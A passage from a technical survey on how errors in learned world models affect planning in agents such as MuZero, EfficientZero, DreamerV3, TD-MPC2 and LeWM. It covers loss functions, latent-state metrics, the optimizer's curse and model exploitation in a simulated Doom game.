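He and colleagues then tested how these errors affect planning. MuZero normally uses its value network to estimate how good a new state is. They replaced this estimate with random rollouts in the model, so that the results would depend more on the model. They also ran some searches with a uniform prior, which treats all actions as equally promising.

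With the uniform prior, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than search with the true dynamics, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy prior restored, search in the learned model improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search with the true dynamics did. It did not improve on the prior in Breakout.

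These results suggest that the policy prior has a second role in MuZero. In AlphaZero, the prior saves time by directing the search to promising moves, and with enough simulations a search with exact rules could do without it. In MuZero, it also keeps the search close to the agent's usual behaviour, where the model is more accurate. He et al. checked this in Cart Pole early in training and found smaller value errors along the paths searched with the policy prior than along those searched with a uniform prior.

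The test was harder than MuZero's normal search. In Lunar Lander, the planner looked up to 128 steps ahead, while training had used only 10. In Breakout, removing the prior hurt planning with the learned model no more than it hurt planning with the real game, so the model may not be the main cause of the failure there. The experiments show that the model is a poor substitute for the game when a planner starts without guidance, but not that it is useless in MuZero's own search, which looks only a short way ahead and uses both networks.

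### When errors cancel

Guei and colleagues suggest that MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model because tree search compares actions by the average value of many imagined states, so values that are too high partly offset values that are too low. In Go, the error in a single predicted value grew with the number of imagined steps, but the error in an average over 15 or 30 successive states was much smaller. In Gomoku, the errors levelled off. In Pong, averaging made no difference, apparently because the values were consistently off in one direction. But the errors stayed within a narrow range, and an error that is the same for every action does not change which action ranks highest.

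They also argue that tree search still converges on the best action if the average error for each action shrinks to zero. That condition would not hold for the locked door, because every imagined state beyond it depends on the same false assumption that the door is open. Averaging over more of these states would not reduce the error.

The effect of a larger search varied by game. Guei and colleagues found that Go and Gomoku agents kept getting stronger with more simulations, and Pong agents stayed at their best score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once simulations reached the thousands, possibly because errors built up in the deeper trees.

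### What search contributes in training and in play

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed search from different parts of MuZero and measured how much performance fell on eight tasks: two Atari games, a small version of Pacman, Sokoban, 9 × 9 Go and controlling three simulated bodies. In the table, a network with random weights scores 0% and the full agent 100%.

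| Search for training targets | Search for actions in training | Search in final play | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step only | No | No | 46.7% |
| Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step only | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training, when it provides better targets for the policy prior and better games to learn from. In a separate comparison that excluded Go, search in final play added 7.4 percentage points. Search in final play was crucial only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum. Training did not need deep search, since agents reached reasonable performance with trees only two steps deep, even in Go and Sokoban.

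When Hamrick and colleagues had trained agents search with the exact simulator instead of their learned model, scores typically rose by only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman was an exception. There the simulator more than doubled the score at 625 simulations, but it also gave the agent information that a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

This seems to conflict with He and colleagues, who found that the true dynamics supported much better planning than the learned model. The difference may be that Hamrick and colleagues kept the value network, so a search could stop after a few steps and use the network's estimate. He and colleagues removed it, so their planner depended entirely on the model.

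Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy prior. Performance fell sharply, even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, trying each of the five actions once and taking the one with the highest value was much worse than following the prior. The likely reason is that the value network, like the model, is inaccurate about actions the agent rarely takes. A policy prior therefore protects the search from errors in both.

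Another experiment tested whether search helps in unfamiliar situations. Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 Pacman mazes were moved to mazes of a different kind. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. Searching with the exact simulator helped more, but scores stayed far below those of an agent trained on the new mazes.

### When the loss prefers a false model

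More experience would correct some of these errors. But Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a loss like MuZero's can be lower for a false model than for the true one, however much data there is. Jiang analyses a simplified version of the loss, which trains a model only to predict the rewards that follow a recorded sequence of actions.

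In Jiang's first example, the game goes to state A or state C with equal probability, whatever the opening move. In A, going left earns 1 and going right earns nothing. In C, the rewards are reversed. A false model always predicts a state B, where either action earns one half. The recorded player acts at random.

Training scores the true model by drawing a state from it and comparing the predicted reward with the real one. The drawn state matches the real state only half the time. When it does not match, the prediction is wrong by 1, so the average squared error is 1/2. The false model's prediction is always wrong by 1/2, so its average squared error is 1/4, and minimizing the error selects the false model.

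This preference can lead to a bad decision. A player who sees the state can go left in A and right in C, and always earn 1. Under the false model, that policy is worth only 0.5. If the game also offered a sure reward of 0.7 at the start, a planner with the false model would take it and earn 0.3 less than it could have.

In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to models that make random predictions. The loss contains an extra term equal to the variance of the model's predictions, so a model can lower its loss by predicting less variation than there really is. In Jiang's example, the true model's predicted rewards have a variance of 1/4, which equals the difference between the two losses.

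MuZero's original dynamics function is deterministic, so this variance term is zero. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic latent model can give the correct average value one step ahead even in a stochastic environment. For stochastic models, they sample several predictions, estimate the variance and subtract it from the loss. In Jiang's example, this correction would reduce the true model's loss to 1/4, the same as the false model's. Training would no longer favor the false model, but it still couldn't identify the true one from rewards alone.

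In experiments, the correction clearly improved a MuZero-style loss on a simulated humanoid but made less difference on a simulated dog. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog, even though the simulator was deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues cite earlier findings that randomness makes it harder for the value estimates to exploit a model's errors.

Jiang's other example is a game with no randomness. A player makes a series of left or right moves, and only the last one affects the reward. Left earns 1 and right earns nothing. A false model predicts the same rewards, except for a reward of 100 for going right every time. With 20 moves, random play produces that sequence about once in a million games, so a training set of ordinary size would almost certainly contain no evidence against the false model. A planner using it would go right every time and earn nothing.

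Yet the data is enough to avoid this mistake. In about half the games, the player goes right on the last move and gets nothing. This evidence doesn't rule out the false model, because that model treats each history of moves as leading to a different state. A model trained to predict the next real state would learn that all histories lead to the same state, and Jiang notes that such training needs far less data.

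### Checking the next state

De Vries and colleagues tried adding such a check to MuZero in two forms. A consistency loss penalises the distance between an imagined state and the encoding of the real observation that followed. A reconstruction loss decodes the imagined state and compares the result with the observation itself. With d for the decoder, these are

consistency loss = ‖sᵏ − h(oₜ₊ₖ)‖²

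reconstruction loss = ‖d(sᵏ) − oₜ₊ₖ‖²

Neither loss helped on CartPole, which ordinary MuZero solved about 75% of the time. On MountainCar both made learning faster, especially the consistency loss, though all versions eventually performed equally well. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the losses help most when rewards are rare, as they are in MountainCar, because the ordinary loss then provides little to learn from. One agent with the consistency loss could still solve MountainCar when it saw only one observation in 200, but De Vries and colleagues ran this test only once for each version.

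The effect was much larger in EfficientZero, a version of MuZero for learning from little data. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested it on 26 Atari games with about two hours of play in each. In the table, a score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to a human player.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |
| EfficientZero without consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
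| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |

EfficientZero makes two other changes. It searches again from positions in old games so that their value targets suit the current policy, and it predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step, whose timing can be hard to predict. In Pong, for example, you can easily see that a paddle that stays still will miss the ball, but it is hard to tell on which frame it will lose the point. Removing either change lowered the scores, but removing the consistency loss lowered them most.

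Ye and colleagues also froze trained networks and fitted decoders to them. Without the consistency loss, the decoder could reconstruct the current screen but not the imagined ones. With the loss, it could also recover the basic picture from imagined states. The imagined states in the network trained without the loss may still have contained the information, but in a different code from the encoded states, as in MountainCar. A decoder fitted to encoded states would not have been able to read that code.

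These losses do not always make an agent play better. Hamrick and colleagues found that a reconstruction loss made the model slightly more accurate but did not change their overall results. Guei and colleagues varied the strength of both losses in Go and Breakout and saw no clear trend in the scores, although the consistency loss made decoded Breakout screens much clearer. The amount of data probably explains much of why the losses help in some cases and not others. A reward is a single number and often zero, while a consistency loss compares hundreds of numbers at every step. That extra information matters most when an agent has only two hours of play to learn from.

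A consistency loss can also make value predictions less accurate. Suppose an action leads equally often to two states with codes −1 and 1, each worth 1. A deterministic model that minimises the consistency loss predicts the average code, 0, and the value network may give that code a value of 0 instead of 1. Voelcker and colleagues show that minimising the consistency loss is guaranteed to be compatible with accurate value prediction only if value is a linear function of the code. Even so, their agents could not learn the humanoid tasks to a useful degree without a consistency loss.

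Some newer designs also change the structure of the latent state. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) presents COMET, which divides the latent state into slots for separate objects and adds a loss for predicting the next state. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) extends EfficientZero V2 and warns that model errors can make the search's value estimates unreliable early in training or when the data is old.

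Other work does not constrain what the latent state represents. *TransZero* (2025) uses a transformer to expand many branches of the search tree at once, which made planning up to 11 times faster in two simple environments without requiring more experience. Faster search makes larger trees practical but does not make the model more accurate. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) looks for guarantees for MuZero-style learning in a much simpler setting, the control of linear systems with random noise.

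### Real planning or better networks

He et al. suspect that MuZero's success owes more to better networks than to planning. Learning to predict several steps ahead may give the networks a richer representation of values and policies than learning one step at a time would. On this view, the model would be useful even if searching with it rarely led MuZero to a better move.

Much of the Atari evidence fits this view. The policy prior plays well by itself, and adding more search soon stops improving play. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on Ms. Pacman with only six simulations per move, too few to try all eight actions, and it still learned an effective policy.

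Better networks are only part of the explanation. In another Ms. Pacman experiment, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network of the same size with Q-learning, a model-free method, instead of search. It learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Hamrick and colleagues found that using full search in training, both for targets and for choosing actions, raised the median score from 46.7% to 90.3%, even when the finished agent did not search. This search used the learned model, so the model must have been accurate enough to help find better moves. By the end of training, the policy prior had learned most of the improvements that search could provide.

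The evidence that MuZero really plans is strongest in Go. MuZero plays better when it searches longer, and because its networks stay the same, the improvement must come from the search. The dynamics function must therefore produce latent states whose values are good enough to compare moves, even if it is wrong about moves that the search seldom tries. He and colleagues did not test any board games, so their results do not contradict this. They also caution that their conclusions may not apply to agents trained with additional losses, such as EfficientZero.

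## Latent world models compared with a simulator

Like EfficientZero, several newer agents learn to match their imagined states to the encodings of real observations, which should keep the two close together. In simulated tasks, researchers can check whether it does, because the simulator gives the true physical state at every step.

### Three models and their training targets

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three models that learn from different targets.

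The first, DreamerV3, comes from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes DreamerV3's latent state as a deterministic part combined with a random part. The model learns to use this state to predict the next one, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It also learns to reconstruct the image, which, according to *MuDreamer* (2024), forces all the information about an observation to pass through the latent state. A policy network then learns only from imagined sequences.

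Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, leave out the decoder. Their agent did well on 104 control tasks, also with one group of settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified form of its loss:

loss = (r̂ − r)² + (Q̂ − y)² + ‖ẑ′ − z′‖²

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, Q̂ is the predicted value of the action, and y is the training target for that value. The last term is a consistency loss like EfficientZero's, which compares the predicted next latent state ẑ′ with z′, the encoding of the real next observation. Before each move, TD-MPC2 searches over short sequences of actions.

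LeWM, from *LeWorldModel* (2026), uses no rewards. It learns from recorded images and actions to predict the next latent state. A model could do this perfectly by giving every image the same latent state, so LeWM's loss has a second term that makes the latent states spread out like a Gaussian distribution. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that without that term, the planner's costs for different plans became almost identical, and success at pushing a block into place fell from 49.3% to 2%.

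The user gives LeWM an image of the goal, and the planner searches for actions using the cross-entropy method. It draws random action sequences, predicts the latent state each one ends in, and scores each sequence by the squared distance between that state and the goal's latent state. It then keeps the best sequences, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats.

| Model | Predicts images | Predicts rewards | Predicts the next latent state | How it chooses actions |
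|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Policy trained in imagination |
| TD-MPC2 | No | Yes, and values | Yes | Short search before each move |
| LeWM | No | No | Yes | Search for the plan that ends nearest the goal |

### Comparing rollouts with real trajectories

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured their two conditions for a faithful model separately. The first is that predicted latent states must match the encodings of what really happens. To test this, they gave each model the start of an episode and the recorded actions, and let it predict H steps without further observations. They then compared its predicted latent state ẑ with the latent state z that the same model gave to what really happened. They call the score latent rollout consistency, or LRC:

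LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²

The sums run over the test episodes, and z̄ is the average encoded state after H steps. A faithful model scores 100% at every H. A model that always predicts the average scores 0%, and a worse one scores below 0%. If the encoded states lie at an average squared distance of 4 from z̄, and the predictions miss by an average squared distance of 1, the score is 75%.

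The second condition is that no two real states share a latent state, whereas a homomorphism would allow them to. A high LRC does not establish this. For example, when a robot arm reaches for a fixed target, a latent state that recorded only the target's position would be perfectly predictable but useless for moving the arm. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also trained probes to read each physical quantity from the latent states. Accurate probes support the second condition but do not prove it.

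The comparison used three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole by moving the cart it hangs from (CartPole), and reaching a small target with a two-jointed arm. Each model learned each task from the true physical state and, separately, from images, with four random seeds each time, for a total of 72 trained models. The test set for each task was 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, with random actions that covered a wide range of states. DreamerV3's predictions are random, so its score used the average of 500 rollouts.

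The models that learned from images often earned high rewards even when their rollouts were poor. The table shows some of the CartPole results, including versions given the true velocities along with a single image.

| Model and input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
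| TD-MPC2, one image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

Given an image and velocities, TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward as with the true state, although its predictions 30 steps ahead were little better than guessing the average. LeWM predicted far better but earned less than a quarter as much reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the reward-trained agents may take shortcuts that suit one task, or that their policy and value networks make up for the faulty model. LeWM has no such networks, so its planner relies on the rollouts. Even good 30-step predictions were not enough, because swinging up a pole takes longer than 30 steps.

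The random test actions may have been harder for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 because they had learned from their own behaviour. MuZero's model was also worst at action sequences its agent would not choose. But the versions that received the true state did much better on the same test, so unfamiliar actions cannot be the whole explanation.

### Where image-based predictions go wrong

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the probes to translate imagined latent states back into physical quantities. In all three models, the pole angles predicted from images diverged from the real trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Errors were largest when the cart or pole was moving fast. As rollouts got longer, the image-based models' scores approached that of a baseline that assumes nothing moves.

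Judging by the probes, one cause is that the models encode velocities less accurately than positions. In most conditions, the probes' error for positions was 0–7% of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers, compared with 3–22% for velocities. The velocity error was much larger for models that learned from images. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is turning, so the model has to work out the velocity from several images.

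When TD-MPC2 saw three images at a time, adding the true velocities raised its ten-step LRC from 29.6% to 80.8% but hardly changed its reward. Adding them lowered DreamerV3's LRC from 63.8% to 37.9%. DreamerV3 received the velocities when it encoded observations but not when it imagined the next state, which may have created a mismatch between the two steps.

In another experiment, the models received the true CartPole state after it had passed through a reversible scrambling function, so no information was lost. LeWM's rollouts and rewards still got worse with each added layer of scrambling, and it solved the task with one layer but not with two. An image is also a complicated function of the physical state, so a model may have trouble learning the dynamics from images even when they contain all the information it needs.

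The tasks were small and had no randomness. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present the results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control requires an accurate model. They do not claim that all latent models fail this way.

### Perfect probes and false dynamics

Accurate probes can also mislead, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider show in a control experiment. They gave a planner the true CartPole simulator instead of a learned world model, then damaged the simulator or the encoding by a known amount.

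In the first version, the planner had access to the true state, but the simulator's transitions had added noise. The planner's representation was the state itself, so a probe could read the state perfectly at any noise level. As the noise increased, though, the rollouts got worse and the reward fell.

The second version also scrambled the coordinates. A linear probe now did badly even when the transitions were exact, while a non-linear probe stayed perfect even when the transitions were very noisy. Neither probe detected the noise. A probe measures what a latent state contains now, but planning also requires predicting how an action will change that state.

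The last version had exact transitions and a noisy encoder. LRC fell sharply because small encoding errors grew during a long rollout. The probes still did well, and the reward could stay high because the planner observed the real state again after every move. So a low LRC does not prove that an agent will plan badly.

### Whether transitions reveal the action

Some other property might predict how well a model plans if reward, probes and rollout accuracy are each not enough alone. Most of the work on this question uses LeWM or similar models, because their plans depend directly on distances between latent states. The usual tasks are TwoRoom, where an agent passes through an opening into another room; PushT, where it pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose; and Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. Success rates for the same model differ widely between papers, which use different amounts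 of training and different distances to the goal.

*ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a good planning model makes actions identifiable, meaning that the latent states before and after a step reveal which action caused the change. If pushing left and pushing right changed the latent state in nearly the same way, a planner would have little basis for choosing between them.

A probe trained on real transitions predicts the action from the encodings of the images before and after it. Across many versions of LeWM on Cube, the probe's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.81 with planning success, compared with 0.50 for accuracy at predicting the next latent state. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

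They also train a probe on predicted transitions, where the model supplies the second latent state, and test each probe on both real and predicted transitions, which gives a 2 × 2 matrix of errors. Because the model receives the action as an input, it can encode the action in its prediction in a way that is unrelated to the action's real effects. A probe trained on predicted transitions would then recover actions almost perfectly from those transitions but fail on real ones.

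Chen and colleagues produced this fault on purpose. They trained versions of LeWM to make actions easier to recover from real transitions, from predicted transitions, or from both. The table shows the results on Cube, with squared errors multiplied by 100.

| Training made actions easier to recover from | Error on real transitions | Error on predicted transitions | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
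| Neither | 36.65 | 37 | 74% |
| Real transitions | 15.87 | 15 | 84% |
| Predicted transitions | 33.77 | 11 | 78% |
| Both | 15.40 | 9 | 84% |

Making real transitions easier to decode helped much more than making predictions easier to decode, except on the easier tasks. In TwoRoom, training on predicted transitions gave the best success rate, 94%, and in PushT both kinds of training reached 100%. The error on real transitions stayed near 80 for every version in TwoRoom, yet all of them succeeded at least 87% of the time. This error can help compare models on one task, but it does not set a threshold that a model has to meet.

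A quickly computed score based on two entries of the matrix correctly ordered 98.81% of pairs of Cube models whose success rates differed by more than 5 percentage points, and 82.84% of all pairs. Chen and colleagues fitted the score's one adjustable weight on models for the same task. With that weight unchanged, the score correctly ordered only 68.54% of pairs of one LeWM model and one DINO-WM model, which uses a ready-made image encoder.

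### The right information in the wrong order

A planner can choose badly even when the latent states contain all the relevant information. Suppose three plans would end 1, 2 and 3 centimetres from the goal, but their latent states lie at distances of 5, 3 and 1 from the goal's latent state. A probe could learn to recover the real distances from the latent states, but LeWM's planner would choose the third plan, the worst of the three, because its latent state is nearest to the goal's.

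Wang, Zuo and colleagues call the missing property decision-metric alignment, which means that the planner's cost function ranks plans in the same order as their real outcomes. To measure it on PushT, they took 30 start-goal pairs, sampled 64 action sequences for each, and ran every sequence in both the model and the simulator. They then calculated the rank correlation between the latent distances and the real ones.

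They compared ordinary LeWM with two versions trained to predict actions as well. One predicts the action between two consecutive latent states. The other, DA-LeWM, also predicts what a demonstrator did next on the way to a goal. Both discard the extra predictors before planning. After one pass through the training data, the results on PushT were:

| Model | Rank correlation of latent and real distance | Planning success |
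|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.280 | 49.3% |
| With action prediction | 0.420 | 64.0% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.412 | 92.7% |

Linear probes for the state and for actions did almost equally well on all of these models, so their results would not have predicted that one model succeeded nearly twice as often as another. The new measure does not fully explain the success rates either, since the last two models have almost the same correlation but their success rates differ by 28.7 points.

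The correlation also depends on which plans the test compares. LeWM's correlation was 0.403 for the planner's first random candidates, 0.227 halfway through the search and 0.036 for the final 30. DA-LeWM's fell from 0.536 to −0.011. By the end of the search, the remaining plans are so similar that the model's ranking of them is close to arbitrary. Each result comes from one training run, and the difference between the models became much smaller with more training, when DA-LeWM reached 98.7% on PushT and LeWM reached 96%.

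Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, found that a model can rank actions wrongly even over a single recorded step. They took a real action and its real result, then looked for the nearby action whose predicted result was closest to the real one. Sometimes the model ranked another action above the recorded one, even though that action ended farther from the real result when they ran it in the simulator. Training the model not to favour such alternatives raised LeWM's success rate from 81.0% to 83.2% on PushT and from 59.0% to 65.0% on Cube.

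Poor planning is weak evidence of a poor model, because the planner may be the cause. A planner may look many steps ahead, score the final predicted state, and then carry out only the first few actions before it plans again. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, point out that the agent may never reach the state that was scored. Scoring the predicted state at the end of the actions the agent carries out fixed the problem on PushT and TwoRoom. On a version of TwoRoom with a misleading layout, planning with the best latent cost succeeded only 26.5% of the time, while steering through intermediate waypoints succeeded 78.8–92.7% of the time.

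### Warning signs that the planner cannot see

Information can also be lost between the encoder and the planner. In *ATLAS*, Fang, Yao and Cheng (2026) tested whether LeWM's internal states show when the agent is somewhere unfamiliar. They scored each state by its average distance from the 50 nearest examples in a set of 1,500 training images, then checked whether high scores predicted failure. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

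| Task | Encoder's image features | LeWM's planning latent | ATLAS's planning latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| TwoRoom | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Cube | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

On all three tasks, the encoder's features gave some warning of failure, but LeWM's final latent state, the only one its planner uses, gave almost none. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the training term that pushes latent states toward a Gaussian distribution, which controls their overall distribution but not which states are close together. ATLAS adds a loss that keeps the relative distances between states similar to those in the encoder's features, and measures the fit to a Gaussian differently.

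The success rate rose from 45.1% to 50.8% on PushT, from 58.0% to 74.0% on TwoRoom and from 48.1% to 50.7% on Cube. The TwoRoom gain probably came from changing the Gaussian term rather than from the restored signal, because that change alone gave 73.9%. On the other two tasks, keeping the relative distances accounted for most or all of the gain.

### Errors that do not change the choice

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests the argument that an agent does not need a faithful model because many errors have no effect on what it does. The test uses a grid where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the 12 numbers in the state matter, such as the agent's position and whether it is carrying the key, and the other six are distractions, such as a colour and a wandering object.

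They added noise to the true dynamics and moved it between the two groups. A model with all its noise in the distractions had a total error of 0.151, and its planner succeeded 97% of the time. A model with most of its noise in the important numbers had a total error of 0.152 and succeeded 37% of the time. They propose measuring only decision-relevant prediction error:

DRPE = (1/H) · Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ (ŝₜⱼ − sₜⱼ)²

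Here sₜⱼ is the true value of number j at step t of an H-step rollout, ŝₜⱼ is the model's prediction, and the weight wⱼ is zero if number j never affects the best decision. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.84 for DRPE and −0.25 for total error.

The result follows partly from the experiment's design. The planner looked up the exact value of each predicted state using only the six important numbers, so errors in the others could not affect its choice. LeWM's planner, by contrast, measures distance across the whole latent vector, so an error in an irrelevant part can change its choice.

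The measure also failed on the seven learned networks in the set. One trained only on the important numbers had the lowest DRPE of the seven, 0.011, but succeeded only 4% of the time. An average over many steps also hides an error in a rare event, even when the whole task depends on that event. Another network had learned from random behaviour that rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it did not predict that picking up the key would leave the agent carrying it, so the door always seemed impassable and the agent never reached the goal.

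In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) give a version of the reply that suits planners like LeWM's. Suppose three plans have true costs of 2, 3 and 6. Predictions of 12, 13 and 16 are each off by 10 but still lead the planner to the best plan, while predictions of 3.1, 2.9 and 6 are much closer but lead it to the second-best. They remove the best-fitting shift and rescaling of the costs, which cannot affect their order, and call the remaining error the Decision-Relevant Residual.

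To test it, they saved 128 of the planner's candidates at each state, ran them all in a simulator, and checked which one each model scored best. They continued training LeWM and DINO-WM on five tasks, in 18 combinations of model, task and training method. Prediction error fell in every case, but choices often did not improve. The fall in the residual had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices, compared with 0.61 for the fall in prediction error. Prediction error fell by 23% in one case on PushT and in another on Cube. In the PushT case, the residual fell by 19%, and training closed 57% of the gap between the choices made with the model and those that perfect predictions would have produced. In the Cube case, the residual fell by only 3%, and training closed 8% of the gap, which could have been chance.

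Averaging the scores of three separately trained copies of a model, with a penalty where the copies disagreed, also reduced the residual, though it cannot remove errors that all the copies share. On PushT with LeWM, this method raised success from 89.6% to 92.0%, while giving a single copy the same computing power did not help. Over nine comparisons planned in advance, the average gain was only half a percentage point.

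### One goal or many

Which errors are harmless depends on the task. Wang, Fan and Huang added a second task to their grid, in which the colour shows which of two exits is the goal and which is a trap. They compared a model that was often wrong about the colour with one that was often wrong about another distraction. Both succeeded 97% of the time on the original task. On the new one, the first model's success rate fell to 82% and the second's stayed at 97%, although the first model had the lower total error.

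An error that affects every plan equally can also become harmful when the goal moves. Suppose two plans would bring an agent to positions 8 and 9 on a line, but its model predicts 10 and 11. If the goal is at 20, the model correctly ranks the second plan as better. If the goal is at 9, the second plan would reach it, but the model predicts that the first plan would end closer. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues prove more generally that a shared error acts like moving the goal, so it can change the order of plans only when it is comparable in size to their distance from the goal.

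The reply is therefore strongest for an agent with one fixed task and weakest for one that must accept any goal, for the same reason that extra goals ruled out false models in the proofs. LeWM must accept any goal, because people choose its goals after training. In Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's experiments, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 were each trained for a single task, and their high rewards are good evidence that their errors did little harm there. But those errors are hard to dismiss as irrelevant detail, because CartPole's state is little more than the position and velocity of the cart and pole, and the predicted pole angle was among the quantities that drifted. If TD-MPC2's model were given a new reward, such as one for parking the cart at a chosen spot, the old value network would no longer help, and the planner would have to depend much more on the model's drifting rollouts.

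## What happens when a planner searches an inaccurate model

A planner that relies on its model's rollouts picks the plan with the highest predicted value. A plan's predicted value can be high because the plan is good or because the model overrates it, so always picking the highest prediction favours overrated plans, even if the planner is not searching for errors. Model exploitation happens when this leads the planner to prefer a policy over one that would do better in the task.

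### Why the winning plan is usually overrated

Suppose two plans are each worth 10, and the model's estimate of each is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, independently of the other. The planner chooses the plan with the higher estimate. Three times out of four, at least one estimate is 12, so the chosen plan's estimate averages 11 although the plan is worth 10. With ten such plans, the chosen plan's estimate is 12 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024.

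*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimate tends to be overrated even when each estimate is right on average. If the options are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, the chosen option's estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

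The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's corrected 2007 figures show this for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart, the winner is overrated by 0.54 standard deviations (they had first reported 0.22). When they are three apart, it is overrated by 0.07. Shared errors also weaken the effect. If the model always overrates or underrates both plans together, the winner's estimate is right on average.

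A planner that searches a learned model can consider thousands of plans, so even rare errors matter. Suppose one plan is worth 12 and the model rates it correctly. All the other plans are worth 10, but the model rates one in a hundred of them at 15, so its average error on these plans is only 0.05. The planner will choose an overrated plan if it finds one. The chance of that is about 10% if it compares the good plan with 10 others, 63% with 100, and nearly 100% with 1,000. With the same model, more search makes a worse choice more likely.

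Evaluating the chosen plan in the same model will not expose the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where every policy has a true value of zero, but the model used to choose a policy assigns the chosen policy a positive value.

### Winning inside a dream

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reported an early case of model exploitation in a version of the shooting game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game.

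Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each screen into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model, which they call a dream.

In the first experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the dream from firing during some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the player could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Nothing like this is possible in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

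Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the model's hidden state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The controller could also steer the simulated game into situations unlike any in the recorded games, where the model's predictions were unreliable.

To counter this, they made the dream less predictable. The second network gives a probability distribution over next states, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draws from it are. They trained a controller at each of several temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

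| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The controller with the highest dream score did worst in the real game. It was trained at temperature 0.10, where the monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so it got a nearly perfect score without learning anything. This result is therefore not clear evidence that a controller found a flaw. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, because in that case the outcome depended on how the player moved.

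Raising the temperature made the model's predictions more random, so exploiting the model's errors became less reliable. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and at 1.30 it was so hard that the controller learned less. Ha and Schmidhuber treat temperature as a setting to tune, and choosing the best value required scores from the real game.

### How much a small error can cost

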